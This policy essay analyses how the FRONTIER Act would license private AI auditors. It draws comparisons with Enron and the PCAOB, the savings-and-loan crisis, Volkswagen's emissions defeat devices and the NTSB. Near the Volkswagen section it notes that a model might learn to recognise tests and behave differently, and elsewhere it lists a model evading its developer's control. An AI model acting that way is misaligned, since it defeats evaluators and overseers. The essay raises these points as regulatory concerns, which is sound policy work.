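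These centres are independent of AI companies but less independent of the NSA, because they work under contracts with the Defense Department, the NSA's parent department. A centre that regularly found fault with the test might worry about losing its next contract. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, a separate proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, suggests a similar centre for the Commerce Department, with its own experts in measuring AI models. If its staff had clearance, they could repeat the NSA's test on a sample of models and publish only how often they reached the same decision as the NSA.

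## Should licensed auditors choose their own tests?

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before Congress, would let private auditors propose the tests they use on the largest developers' AI models. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July. An auditor that wants a licence as an independent verification organization (IVO) would first have to tell the government how it plans to work. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would then decide whether the plan is adequate. Two IVOs could get licences with different plans, one allowing a model a single attempt at each hacking task and the other allowing ten.

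### Which developers need an IVO

The bill divides developers into three tiers. It counts revenue and spending over the previous 36 months, including those of affiliated companies.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
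| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework, register, and hire an auditor every year |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire an IVO |

Probably about ten companies at most would count as very large. Because the upper tiers depend on revenue as well as spending, a company that had spent $15 billion on a powerful model but not yet sold anything would not be required to have a framework or an audit.

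*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the under secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. This restriction makes sense if harmless models keep getting bigger, but it would be a mistake if better algorithms let developers train dangerous models with less computing power.

### Two different checks

A very large developer would face two outside checks that are easy to confuse.

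| | Annual audit | IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Did the developer follow its own safety framework? | Are its framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards adequate? |
| Who does it | Any competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | A licensed IVO |
| How often | Once a year | At least every six months |
| Limits on access | The developer may restrict note-taking and copying | Security rules must be narrow, and the report must describe any important limits |
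| Who receives the report | The developer, which sends officials a redacted copy | The under secretary and the developer at the same time |

A developer's framework might allow one attempt per task and set a threshold of 40 flags. If the developer's model captures 38, the annual auditor can only confirm that the developer followed its framework. An IVO whose plan allows ten attempts would count 66 flags and could report that the framework itself is inadequate. That would be a considerable improvement on the audits in the White House accord.

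The IVO can ask for access to unredacted records, staff, systems and any other information "reasonably necessary" for its work. The access clause doesn't mention model weights, versions without safeguards or computing time. An IVO could argue that these are necessary, but the EU's access rules are clearer because they name weights and source code.

An IVO also has to know what to ask for, and a developer's engineers are the people most likely to tell it. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report a violation. The draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June did include whistleblower protections, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026).

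### What an applicant has to show

An applicant's plan must set out the benchmarks, metrics and methods it will use, and how it will keep them up to date. It must also explain how the applicant will recommend fixes and check that they work, and list its subcontractors and its testers' qualifications. Before granting a licence, the under secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that "every element" of the plan is adequate to ensure that the models the applicant assesses achieve acceptable levels of risk mitigation.

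Taken literally, this requirement is nearly impossible to meet, because no set of hacking tasks can ensure that a model is safe. An under secretary who reads "adequate" generously might approve a plan with one attempt per task. A strict one might license nobody, and then very large developers would never have to hire an IVO, because their one-year deadline runs from the day the under secretary first licenses one with room for a client.

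The under secretary must also write "minimum requirements for assessments" after public comment. These could make every IVO report hacking results after one attempt and after ten, along with the token budget and the margin of error. IVOs could then compete to find better tasks or draw out more of a model's abilities, and outsiders could still compare their results. But the bill doesn't require the minimum to include any of this, so the under secretary will decide how much of the test auditors can choose.

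The regulations must also state the grounds on which an IVO loses its licence, including a misleading plan, a serious departure from the plan, a loss of independence and methods that technology has made obsolete. An IVO can also lose its licence if the models it verified fail to achieve acceptable levels of risk mitigation. It has a defence if it identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make, which gives IVOs a good reason to report problems in writing.

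### Benefits against catastrophes

Under the bill, mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. A catastrophe means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must have contributed in one of the ways the bill lists, such as helping someone build a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

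Suppose an IVO expects a model to bring benefits worth $50 billion and sees a 1% chance that it will cause $1 trillion of damage by disabling a power grid. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model passes. A second IVO agrees about everything except the probability, which it puts at 10%. That raises the expected damage to $100 billion, so the model fails. Both IVOs may have counted 66 flags, because no hacking test can show whether the chance of disaster is 1% or 10%.

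The IVO would also have to forecast a model's benefits to the economy, and people who are good at breaking into networks have no special skill at that. Since the bill counts deaths as well as damage, someone also has to decide how many billions of dollars in benefits outweigh a given risk to life. The bill seems to leave much of that value judgment to private auditors and the official who licenses them.

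Regulators in other fields do weigh benefits against risks. A drug regulator may approve a medicine with dangerous side effects because it saves more patients than it harms. But the patients who take the risk also receive the benefit, whereas a company could profit from a model that endangers people who have never used it.

The definition may also be too lenient for very useful models. If a $10 million safeguard would cut the chance of disabling the grid from 1% to 0.5%, it would prevent $5 billion of expected damage. Read literally, the definition wouldn't require that safeguard, because the model's benefits already outweighed the risk. The under secretary could fix this by requiring frameworks to include any safeguard that reduces expected damage by much more than it costs.

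### Regulatory markets

The idea of licensing private bodies to oversee AI predates the bill. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed it in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). The government would set the outcomes it wanted, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Companies would have to buy oversight from a licensed private regulator, and these regulators would compete to achieve the outcomes more cheaply or effectively. The government would supervise the regulators and revoke the licences of any that failed.

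Dean Ball, who later advised the Trump White House on AI, proposed a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Developers that chose certification by a government-authorised private body would get protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. If that protection depends on the certifier keeping its licence, developers have a reason to avoid a certifier that is obviously too lenient.

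The FRONTIER Act makes oversight compulsory, as Hadfield and Clark suggested, but it gives the legal protection to the auditor. Nobody could sue a licensed IVO over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, except for wilful misconduct that leads to death or serious injury. The victim would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence.

Without some protection, one disaster could bankrupt a small nonprofit, so few nonprofits would apply for a licence. But immunity this broad removes a penalty that would work even if the under secretary did nothing. The developer also has less at stake than under Ball's plan, because it can hire another IVO if its current one loses its licence.

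### Would competition produce better tests?

Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has promoted independent verification across the US, welcomed the bill because it "does not freeze a single testing method into statute". Fathom expects competing organisations to improve their methods and keep up with the science. This is plausible because an ISO standard takes up to three years by default, while an IVO could try a new way of testing agents next month, provided its plan allows such changes. IVOs could also pay better salaries than the government.

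Using a variety of tests can also expose mistakes. If several auditors had measured the same models with their own programming tests, someone might have noticed the faulty grading in SWE-bench Verified sooner. But the bill requires each developer to hire only one IVO, so usually nobody would test the same model in two ways, and the variety of methods wouldn't give anyone a fair comparison.

Competition also improves a product mainly when buyers want something better and can recognise it. Here the developer buys a test that mainly protects the public. Fathom answers that verifiers will be "accountable for real-world outcomes", because the government can revoke the licence of one whose work proves inadequate.

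Catastrophes are too rare to provide that discipline by themselves. Suppose each developer has a 1% chance of a catastrophe per year under a careful IVO and a 3% chance under a careless one. If each IVO oversees two developers for five years, the careful one has about a 90% chance of a clean record (0.99¹⁰), and the careless one about a 74% chance (0.97¹⁰). The government would learn very little from a clean record about which IVO was doing better work.

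The under secretary could evaluate an IVO without waiting for a catastrophe. Developers must report incidents such as stolen weights or a loss of control, and the under secretary could check whether the IVO had warned of the weakness involved. Repeating some of the IVO's tests would provide evidence even sooner.

### Fees against the licence

The main objection to letting developers hire their auditors is that they will hire the most lenient ones. Suppose an IVO makes a profit of $20 million a year, a quarter of it from one developer. Its approved plan allows between one and ten attempts per task, depending on the circumstances. The developer says it will move to a rival IVO unless this one allows only one attempt.

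The IVO will make $75 million over five years if it refuses and loses the client, or $100 million if it agrees and keeps its licence. The table shows what it can expect to make if it agrees, assuming it reports every six months and loses its licence as soon as somebody exposes the lenient test.

| How lenient tests come to light | Chance of losing the licence after each report | Expected profit if lenient | Profit if strict |
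|---|---|---|---|
| Only through a serious incident | 1% | $96 million | $75 million |
| The government repeats one assessment in 20 | 5% | $80 million | $75 million |
| The government repeats one assessment in 10 | 10% | $65 million | $75 million |

In this example, the government has to repeat roughly one assessment in 15 to make strictness more profitable than leniency. But if the developer provides half of the IVO's profit, the strict IVO makes only $50 million, and even repeating one in ten is not enough. This is a serious problem because there are so few very large developers that losing any one of them could cost an IVO much of its income.

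The example leaves out professional pride and reputation. Some developers will want a strict IVO because its approval is worth more to investors and customers, and Anthropic chose to give METR access that nobody required. But a developer with something to hide has the most reason to look for a lenient IVO, so the market could fail for the most dangerous company even if it works well for most others.

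The July bill has some protections against this. The under secretary would have to write rules on conflicts of interest and funding. Reports would go to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't privately ask for a more favorable version of the submitted report before the under secretary saw it. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on how many IVOs there are, whether they have enough capacity and how independent they are.

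The under secretary can also require an extra assessment at any time, including to reproduce an IVO's findings, and the U.S. House bill seems to allow another IVO to do it. This may be the bill's most useful safeguard, but the bill sets no minimum number of repeat assessments, and an under secretary with a small staff might order none.

Other protections are weaker than they could be. The bill itself forbids payments that depend on the result of the annual audit, but it leaves the equivalent rules for IVOs to the under secretary. It doesn't require developers to change IVOs every few years or to explain why they dropped one.

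An IVO could also be lenient without breaking any rule. If its approved plan specifies one attempt per task and it makes one attempt, repeating the test will produce the same 38 flags. The under secretary would have to make ten attempts per task, find 66 flags and conclude that the approved plan was never adequate. Officials may be reluctant to admit that, especially if the only other licensed IVO has no room for another client. It would be easier to prevent leniency when approving the plan.

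### After a bad report

If an IVO recommends changes, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do. The IVO then has seven days to give its opinion of that response. Within 30 days of the original report, the developer must send the under secretary a summary that includes the IVO's opinion.

The bill sets fines of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an IVO, refusing access or missing a report. It sets no fine for leaving the model unchanged, although the under secretary's regulations might require corrective action in some circumstances. A developer might satisfy the law by explaining why it disagreed with the IVO. The public would get a redacted copy of the IVO's report, which could embarrass the developer into acting.

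The government's powers increase sharply if the IVO decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The IVO must then refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce as soon as practicable and within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend the model's development, release or internal use. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary renews it based on a new finding. Violations carry fines of up to $10 million a day, and wilful ones can lead to prison.

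Fathom supports the bill but asks for more ways to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent. The bill has a reporting duty for ordinary failures and a shutdown power for emergencies, but very little in between. An IVO that finds a serious but not immediate danger may feel pressure to exaggerate it so that the government acts, or to play it down because a referral could shut down its client's main product.

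The emergency section contains the bill's clearest link between measurement and enforcement. If the Secretary has published methods that bear on the danger, the department must apply them before making a full finding. If a published protocol specified ten attempts, for example, the developer would know in advance that the government would use ten. But if the Secretary has published no methods, the bill requires no technical assessment, so a Secretary who wants discretion has a reason not to publish any.

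### Letting the government choose the auditor

The July bill leaves the choice of IVO to the developer. On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a revised version, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. One revision would have the government assign evaluators. The full text was still unpublished ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), so it is unclear how broadly assignment would apply or who would pay.

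Assigning IVOs to developers would remove the main temptation in the example. If the developer can't dismiss its IVO, the IVO doesn't lose a quarter of its profit by allowing ten attempts. It could still soften a report if it hoped to sell the developer other services or if its staff hoped to work there, so the government would also need rules against such sales and hires.

Good evidence for assignment comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally, factories chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from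 a central fund and had other teams repeat some of the measurements. Auditors then reported much more honestly, and the factories polluted less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve without central payment and repeat measurements. It also had an advantage that AI testing lacks, because a second team could measure the same chimney and compare the result with a legal limit. Two IVOs that count 38 and 66 flags may both be honest, and assigning them at random would only leave a developer's test to chance.

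Assignment also weakens the case for a market, because IVOs no longer win clients by doing better work. The government could restore some competition by giving more assessments to the IVOs that find the most problems, but officials would then have to judge whose methods are best. Officials could also favour a politically connected developer by sending it a lenient IVO. Random assignment among qualified IVOs would reduce that risk, with exceptions for conflicts of interest and for models that need special expertise.

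Another November revision could protect the public if the federal scheme proves weak. The July version would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers concerning outside audits, risk transparency and incident reports. Trahan's office said the clause was aimed at laws such as those in California, New York and Illinois. These states could have lost their rules before the federal government had licensed any IVO. Broadband Breakfast reports that the revised version would preserve state laws that protect people better than the federal law does.

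The bill had not passed by early December, and it will lapse if it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress. Trahan may therefore have more influence over the next version of the bill.

### An office created in one line

Almost everything in the licensing scheme depends on the under secretary, but the July bill creates the position in a single line of its definitions. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* observes that the bill authorises no budget for the office and gives it no special power to hire experts. Developers' fees would cover only the registration system. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the under secretary without Senate confirmation, though the department's other under secretaries need it.

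The office would have 180 days from the bill's passage to write rules for safety frameworks, IVO licences and changes to models. Federal rules often take more than a year, and this office would first have to find staff. It would then have to review every element of each applicant's plan, read the assessments, handle incident reports and advise the Secretary on emergencies.

The June draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), was better on this point. It gave most of these jobs to CAISI's director, authorised $100 million a year for three years, and permitted pay above the usual government scale for technical experts. CAISI would also have written voluntary standards for AI security, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. The people judging IVOs' methods would therefore have had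 colleagues who develop and run such tests. The FRONTIER Act doesn't mention CAISI.

A weak office would probably give auditors more influence than the bill intends. If three applicants know far more about testing than the officials reading their plans, the officials may approve whatever looks professional and use the first plan as a model for the rest. Private auditors would then be setting the standards with government approval, and whoever applied first would have an advantage.

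Khan raised a related problem in June with OpenAI's proposal for a federal law. Khan called the proposal a list of obligations that is "really a sequence with unstated prerequisites", because its evaluations and audits rely on methods that do not yet exist. The criticism applies only partly to the FRONTIER Act, which asks applicants to produce the methods. But an official choosing between a plan with one attempt and a plan with ten still needs a basis for the choice.

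Before granting any licences, the under secretary could get that basis by having every applicant test the same few older models. If one applicant finds 66 flags and another finds 38 on the same model, officials can ask both to explain the difference, have a third team check it, and use what they learn to write the minimum requirements for assessments. This would take longer than 180 days, but officials would know much more about the tests they were approving.

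## What do accounting, car emissions and air accident investigation show?

Under the FRONTIER Act, one official would license AI auditors, approve their tests and check their work. Older industries have mostly divided these jobs among several bodies, and have had decades to find out what goes wrong.

| | Who writes the measurement rules | Who checks | Who can impose consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
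| US company accounts | FASB, a private board | Audit firms check companies, and the PCAOB checks audit firms | The SEC, and the PCAOB for audit firms |
| US savings and loans, early 1980s | The Federal Home Loan Bank Board | The same board | The same board |
| European car emissions before 2017 | The EU | National authorities, using tests that carmakers paid for | National authorities |
| US aviation | The FAA | The FAA, with the NTSB investigating accidents | The FAA |

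### Who checks a company's accounts

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) writes the rules for measuring an American company's profits and debts. The company applies them and hires an audit firm to check the result. Another body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), polices the audit firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, oversees both boards. The SEC (2026) lists the PCAOB's jobs as registering audit firms, setting auditing standards, carrying out inspections and pursuing disciplinary cases.

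If AI testing worked this way, the equivalent of FASB would decide whether a model gets one attempt or ten at each hacking task. The equivalent of the PCAOB would check that auditors made the attempts and counted the flags correctly.

The PCAOB exists because of Enron, a Houston energy trader that hid debts and bad investments in partnerships it left out of its accounts. Accounting guidance allowed the omission if an independent investor had put up at least 3% of a partnership's capital. Enron had quietly helped to fund the 3% in one partnership, Chewco. In November 2001 it corrected its accounts, cutting its past reported profits by nearly $600 million, and it filed for bankruptcy within a month.

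Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $52 million from the company in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Oversight from outside the profession was weak. The accountants' own association wrote the auditing standards, and the big firms reviewed one another. In January 2002, a month after Enron's bankruptcy, Andersen announced that it had passed its latest review, conducted by Deloitte.

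Both the measurement rule and the checking had failed, and different bodies fixed them. FASB replaced the 3% test in 2003 with one based on who bears most of a partnership's losses. Congress had passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, which created the PCAOB after the Enron and WorldCom scandals (Thomson Reuters, *Former regulators, academics say provision to eliminate PCAOB violates Byrd Rule*). The Act stopped auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It also gave FASB a guaranteed income from a fee on listed companies, so it no longer had to ask for donations from firms with a stake in its rules.

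Companies still choose and pay their auditors. *Public vs Private Bodies*, a comparison of nine auditing regimes by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, links this arrangement to leniency. The PCAOB's inspections are meant to counteract that leniency.

### The 2025 inspection results

The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year and the others at least once every three years. Its main published figure is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor signed off without enough evidence. An audit can be deficient in this way even if the company's accounts are right. The rates in the table come from *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026), which took them from the August 2026 reports.

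| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| The "Big Four" above, combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

The Center for Audit Quality (2026), an industry body, reports that the rate for all six firms together fell from 26% in 2024 to 13% in 2025. Smaller firms do worse. The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) reports that the 2024 rate with them included was 39%, down from 46% in 2023. Inspectors pick audits largely because they look risky, so none of these rates describes a typical audit.

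EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff for its improvement. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), a post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, is sceptical. Inspectors looked at 64 audits per firm, and the post puts the odds that chance alone explains the Big Four's improvement at 1 in 14,000. Continuing the earlier trend would have given a rate of 14% to 17%, so something else changed, possibly the inspections.

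Firms can challenge a draft report before the PCAOB's board and then ask the SEC to review the findings. In 2025 the board gave all four firms' reports the same date. In 2026 the dates were spread over nine weeks, and EY's was last. That pattern would fit a firm persuading someone to remove findings, though the post describes this as speculation about a confidential process. The post also notes that the PCAOB published a staff study of the previous year's improvement but has said nothing about this much larger one.

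An AI supervisor will face the same problem whenever scores change. If developers' safeguards fail 20% of tests one year and 8% the next, either the safeguards or the testers may have changed. To find out which, each year's inspectors could regrade a few of the previous year's cases without seeing the earlier grades. AI testers could do this more easily than accountants, because they can rerun an old model exactly as it was.

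The law requires the PCAOB to publish a report on every inspection, so outsiders could at least notice the oddity in the audit figures. They had no way to spot a similar oddity in CAISI's evaluations in the second half of 2026.

### The attempt to fold the PCAOB into the SEC

House Republicans tried to abolish the PCAOB in 2025 through a budget bill. The SEC would have taken over its work within a year, according to TXCPA's *Saved by the Byrd Rule* (2025). The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. In June the Senate parliamentarian ruled that the PCAOB provision changed policy rather than the budget and would therefore need 60 votes, as Journal of Accountancy's *Elimination of PCAOB can’t remain in budget bill, Senate official rules* explains. It was then removed from the bill.

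The PCAOB was still a separate body in early December 2026, but the SEC had changed it a good deal without any new law. The SEC replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and approved a 2026 budget of $362.1 million, down 9.4%. It presented the budget approval as a check on the board's "considerable authority" over audit firms (SEC, 2026).

It is less clear who will punish bad auditors. In March the SEC advertised jobs in a new group that will investigate them, which National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) suggested may mean the SEC will become the main enforcer. But the PCAOB doesn't seem to have given up the work, since in November it reorganised its enforcement division into five units, including a "Super Intelligence Unit" (Ceresney, June and Flinn, *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement*, 2026).

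The PCAOB's new chairman, Jim Logothetis, also wants inspectors to spend less time on individual audits and more on firms' systems of quality control, according to Vien's *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*. That could catch problems that affect hundreds of audits at once. But inspectors find out whether a quality system works mainly by reopening individual audits. An inspector of AI auditors who read their procedures but never repeated a test would likewise have trouble telling whether those procedures worked.

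The PCAOB's recent history suggests that legal independence would give an AI equivalent only limited protection. Whoever appoints an inspectorate's board and approves its budget can make it more cautious without changing its powers. The US administration has shown this with CAISI, which never had legal protection.

Much of the rest depends on measurement rules that AI lacks. A PCAOB inspector can ask whether the auditor had enough evidence for a revenue figure because FASB's rules define revenue. Those rules leave room for judgment, as Enron showed, but accountants who disagree are at least arguing about the same dollars, and someone can eventually count the cash. An AI version of the PCAOB would have no such rules, so it couldn't determine whether an auditor who reported 38 flags should have reported 66.

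### When the supervisor changed the accounting

American savings and loan associations, or thrifts, took short-term deposits and lent the money as fixed-rate mortgages lasting decades. This worked until interest rates rose sharply. The thrifts' average cost of funds went from 7% in 1978 to just over 11% in 1982 (Breeden, 1991, *Thumbs on the Scale*), while the income from their old mortgages barely changed.

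By the end of 1982, 415 thrifts with $220 billion in assets were insolvent if intangible assets were excluded. A later estimate in the FDIC's *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking* put the cost of closing them at about $25 billion, but the fund that insured their depositors had $6.3 billion.

The Federal Home Loan Bank Board controlled that fund. It also supervised the thrifts, promoted their growth to encourage home ownership, and set the rules for measuring their capital, the cushion that protects depositors from losses. The Board couldn't afford to find hundreds of thrifts insolvent. Between November 1980 and January 1982, it cut the capital requirement from 5% to 3% and loosened the rules for calculating capital.

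A thrift that sold a mortgage at a loss could spread the loss over ten years and record the remaining loss as an asset. New thrifts had 20 years to build up to the full capital requirement of 3% of liabilities, so in its first year a thrift needed only a twentieth of that, or 0.15%. With $2 million of capital, it could take on $1.3 billion in liabilities.

The most important change concerned goodwill, the amount a buyer pays for a company beyond what its assets are worth. Suppose a healthy thrift takes over an insolvent one that owes depositors $100,000 and has a mortgage with a face value of $100,000. The mortgage is worth only $80,000 because it pays an old, low rate of interest. The buyer records the missing $20,000 as goodwill, which counts as an asset, so the books no longer show a shortfall.

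The buyer then gradually writes off the goodwill as an expense and records the mortgage's return to face value as income. When both took ten years, the $2,000 yearly expense cancelled out the $2,000 yearly income. In 1982 the Bank Board let thrifts spread the goodwill over as much as 40 years. Over 40 years, the yearly expense fell to $500 while the income stayed at $2,000, so taking over an insolvent thrift added $1,500 a year to reported profits for a decade.

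Thrifts' goodwill rose from $7.9 billion in June 1982 to $22 billion at the end of 1983, when it made up 67% of their capital as the Bank Board measured it. Many of them met the capital requirements on paper, so they kept growing and took bigger risks with insured deposits. The clean-up eventually cost about $160 billion, more than six times the estimate for early 1983.

Interest rates, not the accounting rules, caused the original losses. Fraud, reckless lending and a shortage of examiners added to the cost. White, a former member of the Bank Board, stresses in his retrospective *The Savings and Loan Debacle* that safety regulation weakened just as legislators let thrifts into riskier businesses. Breeden blames the accounting more heavily, but as chairman of the SEC he was arguing that his agency, not the banking regulators, should enforce disclosure rules for banks.

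A separate standard-setter would have helped less than one might expect. The 40-year limit for goodwill came from ordinary accounting principles, which private bodies had written. According to the FDIC, the Bank Board generally used whichever rules were more lenient, its own or the ordinary ones. In the mid-1980s, a task force chaired by Vice President Bush recommended that the Bank Board use the same capital and accounting standards as the FDIC. Congress did not require this until 1989.

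The Bank Board's problem could easily arise in AI. Suppose a government has called its country's leading models safe, and its testers then find that three of them cross a danger threshold when allowed ten attempts per task. Acting on the result would mean delaying products from companies that ministers regard as vital to the economy. If the testing agency also writes the protocol, it could easily avoid those delays by allowing fewer attempts. That would be harder if a separate body wrote the protocol, provided the supervisor had to use that protocol and couldn't choose the more lenient of two.

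The effects of a lenient standard can be harder to detect in AI than in accounting. An insolvent thrift eventually runs out of money, and its loss can then be measured in dollars. If a lenient test misses a model's dangerous ability, years may pass without any visible consequence, or someone may misuse the model in a way that no one ever traces back to it.

### Twenty minutes on rollers

For decades, the EU tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, running them through a fixed sequence of speeds. The sequence lasted just under 20 minutes and covered 11 km at an average of 34 km/h. Drivers accelerated slowly, taking 26 seconds to get from a standstill to 50 km/h. The fixed sequence made cars easy to compare, but engineers also knew exactly which driving conditions counted.

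The EU wrote the emissions test, and national authorities approved the cars, usually relying on tests that carmakers paid private firms to run or witness. An approval from one member state was valid in all the others, so a carmaker could choose which authority to use. It could also prepare its car for the test, for instance by pumping the tyres hard.

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research nonprofit, compared official carbon dioxide figures with drivers' own fuel records. New cars emitted about 9% more on the road than in the laboratory in 2001, and 42% more in 2015. Over the same years, the official average for new cars fell from about 170 grams per kilometre to 120, or nearly 30%. With the gap added back, the average fell from about 185 grams to 170, or only 8%, so most of the official reduction did not occur on the road.

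The figures for nitrogen oxides, which damage people's lungs, were even worse. The EU cut its limit for diesel cars from 500 milligrams per kilometre in 2000 to 80 in 2014. The ICCT analysed road tests of 15 modern diesels that year and found that they emitted about 560 milligrams per kilometre on average, which was about seven times the new limit and also above the limit from 2000.

The EU's own scientists, using portable equipment, had reported large gaps of this kind in 2011. Legal compliance depended mainly on the laboratory test, so carmakers could exploit much of the gap without clearly breaking the law, and an inspector with better evidence had little to enforce.

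### How researchers exposed Volkswagen

The ICCT expected diesel cars sold in the US to be cleaner, because the US had stricter limits, and thought they might be a good example for Europe. It paid a team at West Virginia University to test three of them on the road in 2013. The researchers put portable instruments in the boot, ran a hose to the exhaust pipe, and drove one of the cars from Los Angeles to Seattle and back.

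The BMW mostly stayed within the limit for nitrogen oxides. The Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. Yet both Volkswagens had passed when the California Air Resources Board, the state's regulator, tested them in its laboratory.

The university published its results in May 2014. It had no power to demand an explanation, but the California regulator and the federal Environmental Protection Agency did. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and offered a software fix that December. The California regulator tested the repaired cars and found they still emitted too much. The two regulators then refused to approve the company's diesels for the 2016 model year, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted what it had done.

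Volkswagen's software used the steering wheel position, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running to detect whether the car was on rollers. It switched the emissions controls fully on during a test and turned them down on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the limit. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. In 2017 Volkswagen agreed to pay $4.3 billion in US criminal and civil penalties, as well as much larger sums to buy back cars and compensate their owners.

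American regulators could punish Volkswagen even though its cars had passed the official test, because US law also banned "defeat devices", equipment that weakens emissions controls in normal driving. An AI statute could likewise set a test protocol and separately forbid developers to make a model behave differently when it detects the test. That would also deal with the fair-notice problem, because the statute would tell developers in advance that such cheating was illegal.

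But Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software on purpose. A model might learn to recognise tests during training without anyone intending it, and prosecutors would then find no guilty engineer. A rule for AI would probably have to require developers to look for such behaviour and report it, whether or not they meant to cause it.

### Testing on the road

Since September 2017, new car models in the EU have had to pass a road test as well as a laboratory test. The car carries portable instruments on a drive of 90 to 120 minutes through town, country and motorway traffic. The route, weather and driving style can vary within limits, so engineers can't tune the engine to a known sequence. The EU also introduced a longer and more realistic laboratory test.

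The road test needed a rule for uncertainty, because portable instruments are less precise than laboratory ones. The EU let cars exceed the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams by a set factor.

| New models from | Permitted multiple of the limit | Nitrogen oxides allowed on the road |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | 2.1 | 168 mg/km |
| January 2020 | 1.43 | 114 mg/km |
| September 2023 | 1.1 | 88 mg/km |

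Even the first of these was far below the 560 milligrams that the ICCT had found. Still, carmakers got the benefit of the doubt, and measurement error accounted for only part of the factor of 2.1. Member states had insisted on more generous factors than the Commission first proposed, to give the industry time. Paris, Brussels and Madrid sued, arguing that the Commission had in effect raised a limit set by the legislature. They won in 2018 but lost on appeal in 2022, when the EU's highest court ruled that the cities had no standing. A tolerance that an AI regulator describes as purely technical may also be partly a political concession.

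Cars' official carbon dioxide figures still come from laboratory tests. The ICCT found that the new test had cut the gap between official and real-world emissions in Germany to about 8% for cars from 2018, but by 2022 the gap had risen back to 14%. New cars now also record their actual fuel use, and the European Commission collects the data, so it can track the gap without relying on volunteers.

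The EU also changed its inspection powers. Since 2020 the Commission has been able to test cars already on sale, order recalls, and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car. Before that, it depended on national authorities, some of which were reluctant to embarrass an important local employer.

AI testers can use some of this directly. They can sign up for a model as ordinary customers, without notifying the developer, and compare its behaviour with the official results.

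The equivalent of a road test for a model, testing the version that customers use, mostly measures its safeguards, though, because that version may refuse to hack anything. Measuring the underlying ability still requires special access. Nitrogen oxide is also the same substance in the laboratory and on the road, whereas a model's success at hacking a simulated network only suggests what it could do to a hospital.

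A bigger difference between cars and AI is the pace of change. Europe's old laboratory cycle stayed in use for about a quarter of a century. Volkswagen's diesels had been on sale in America for more than four years when the researchers tested them, and they were still on the road when the company confessed to regulators 16 months after the university's report. An AI model could easily be out of use by then. The recorded fuel data suggest that it would be better to collect evidence continuously from AI models in use than to wait for an outside team to become suspicious.

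### Recommendations that need an answer

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil air accident in the US and serious accidents on railways, roads and water. It can't make rules or fine anyone. It works out the probable cause and recommends changes, mostly to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which writes and enforces aviation safety rules.

Air accident investigators bring in the manufacturer and the airline for their technical knowledge but write the conclusions themselves. The law bars the board's report, including its finding of probable cause, from lawsuits for damages. This helps keep the inquiry separate from arguments over who should pay, and may let engineers talk more freely.

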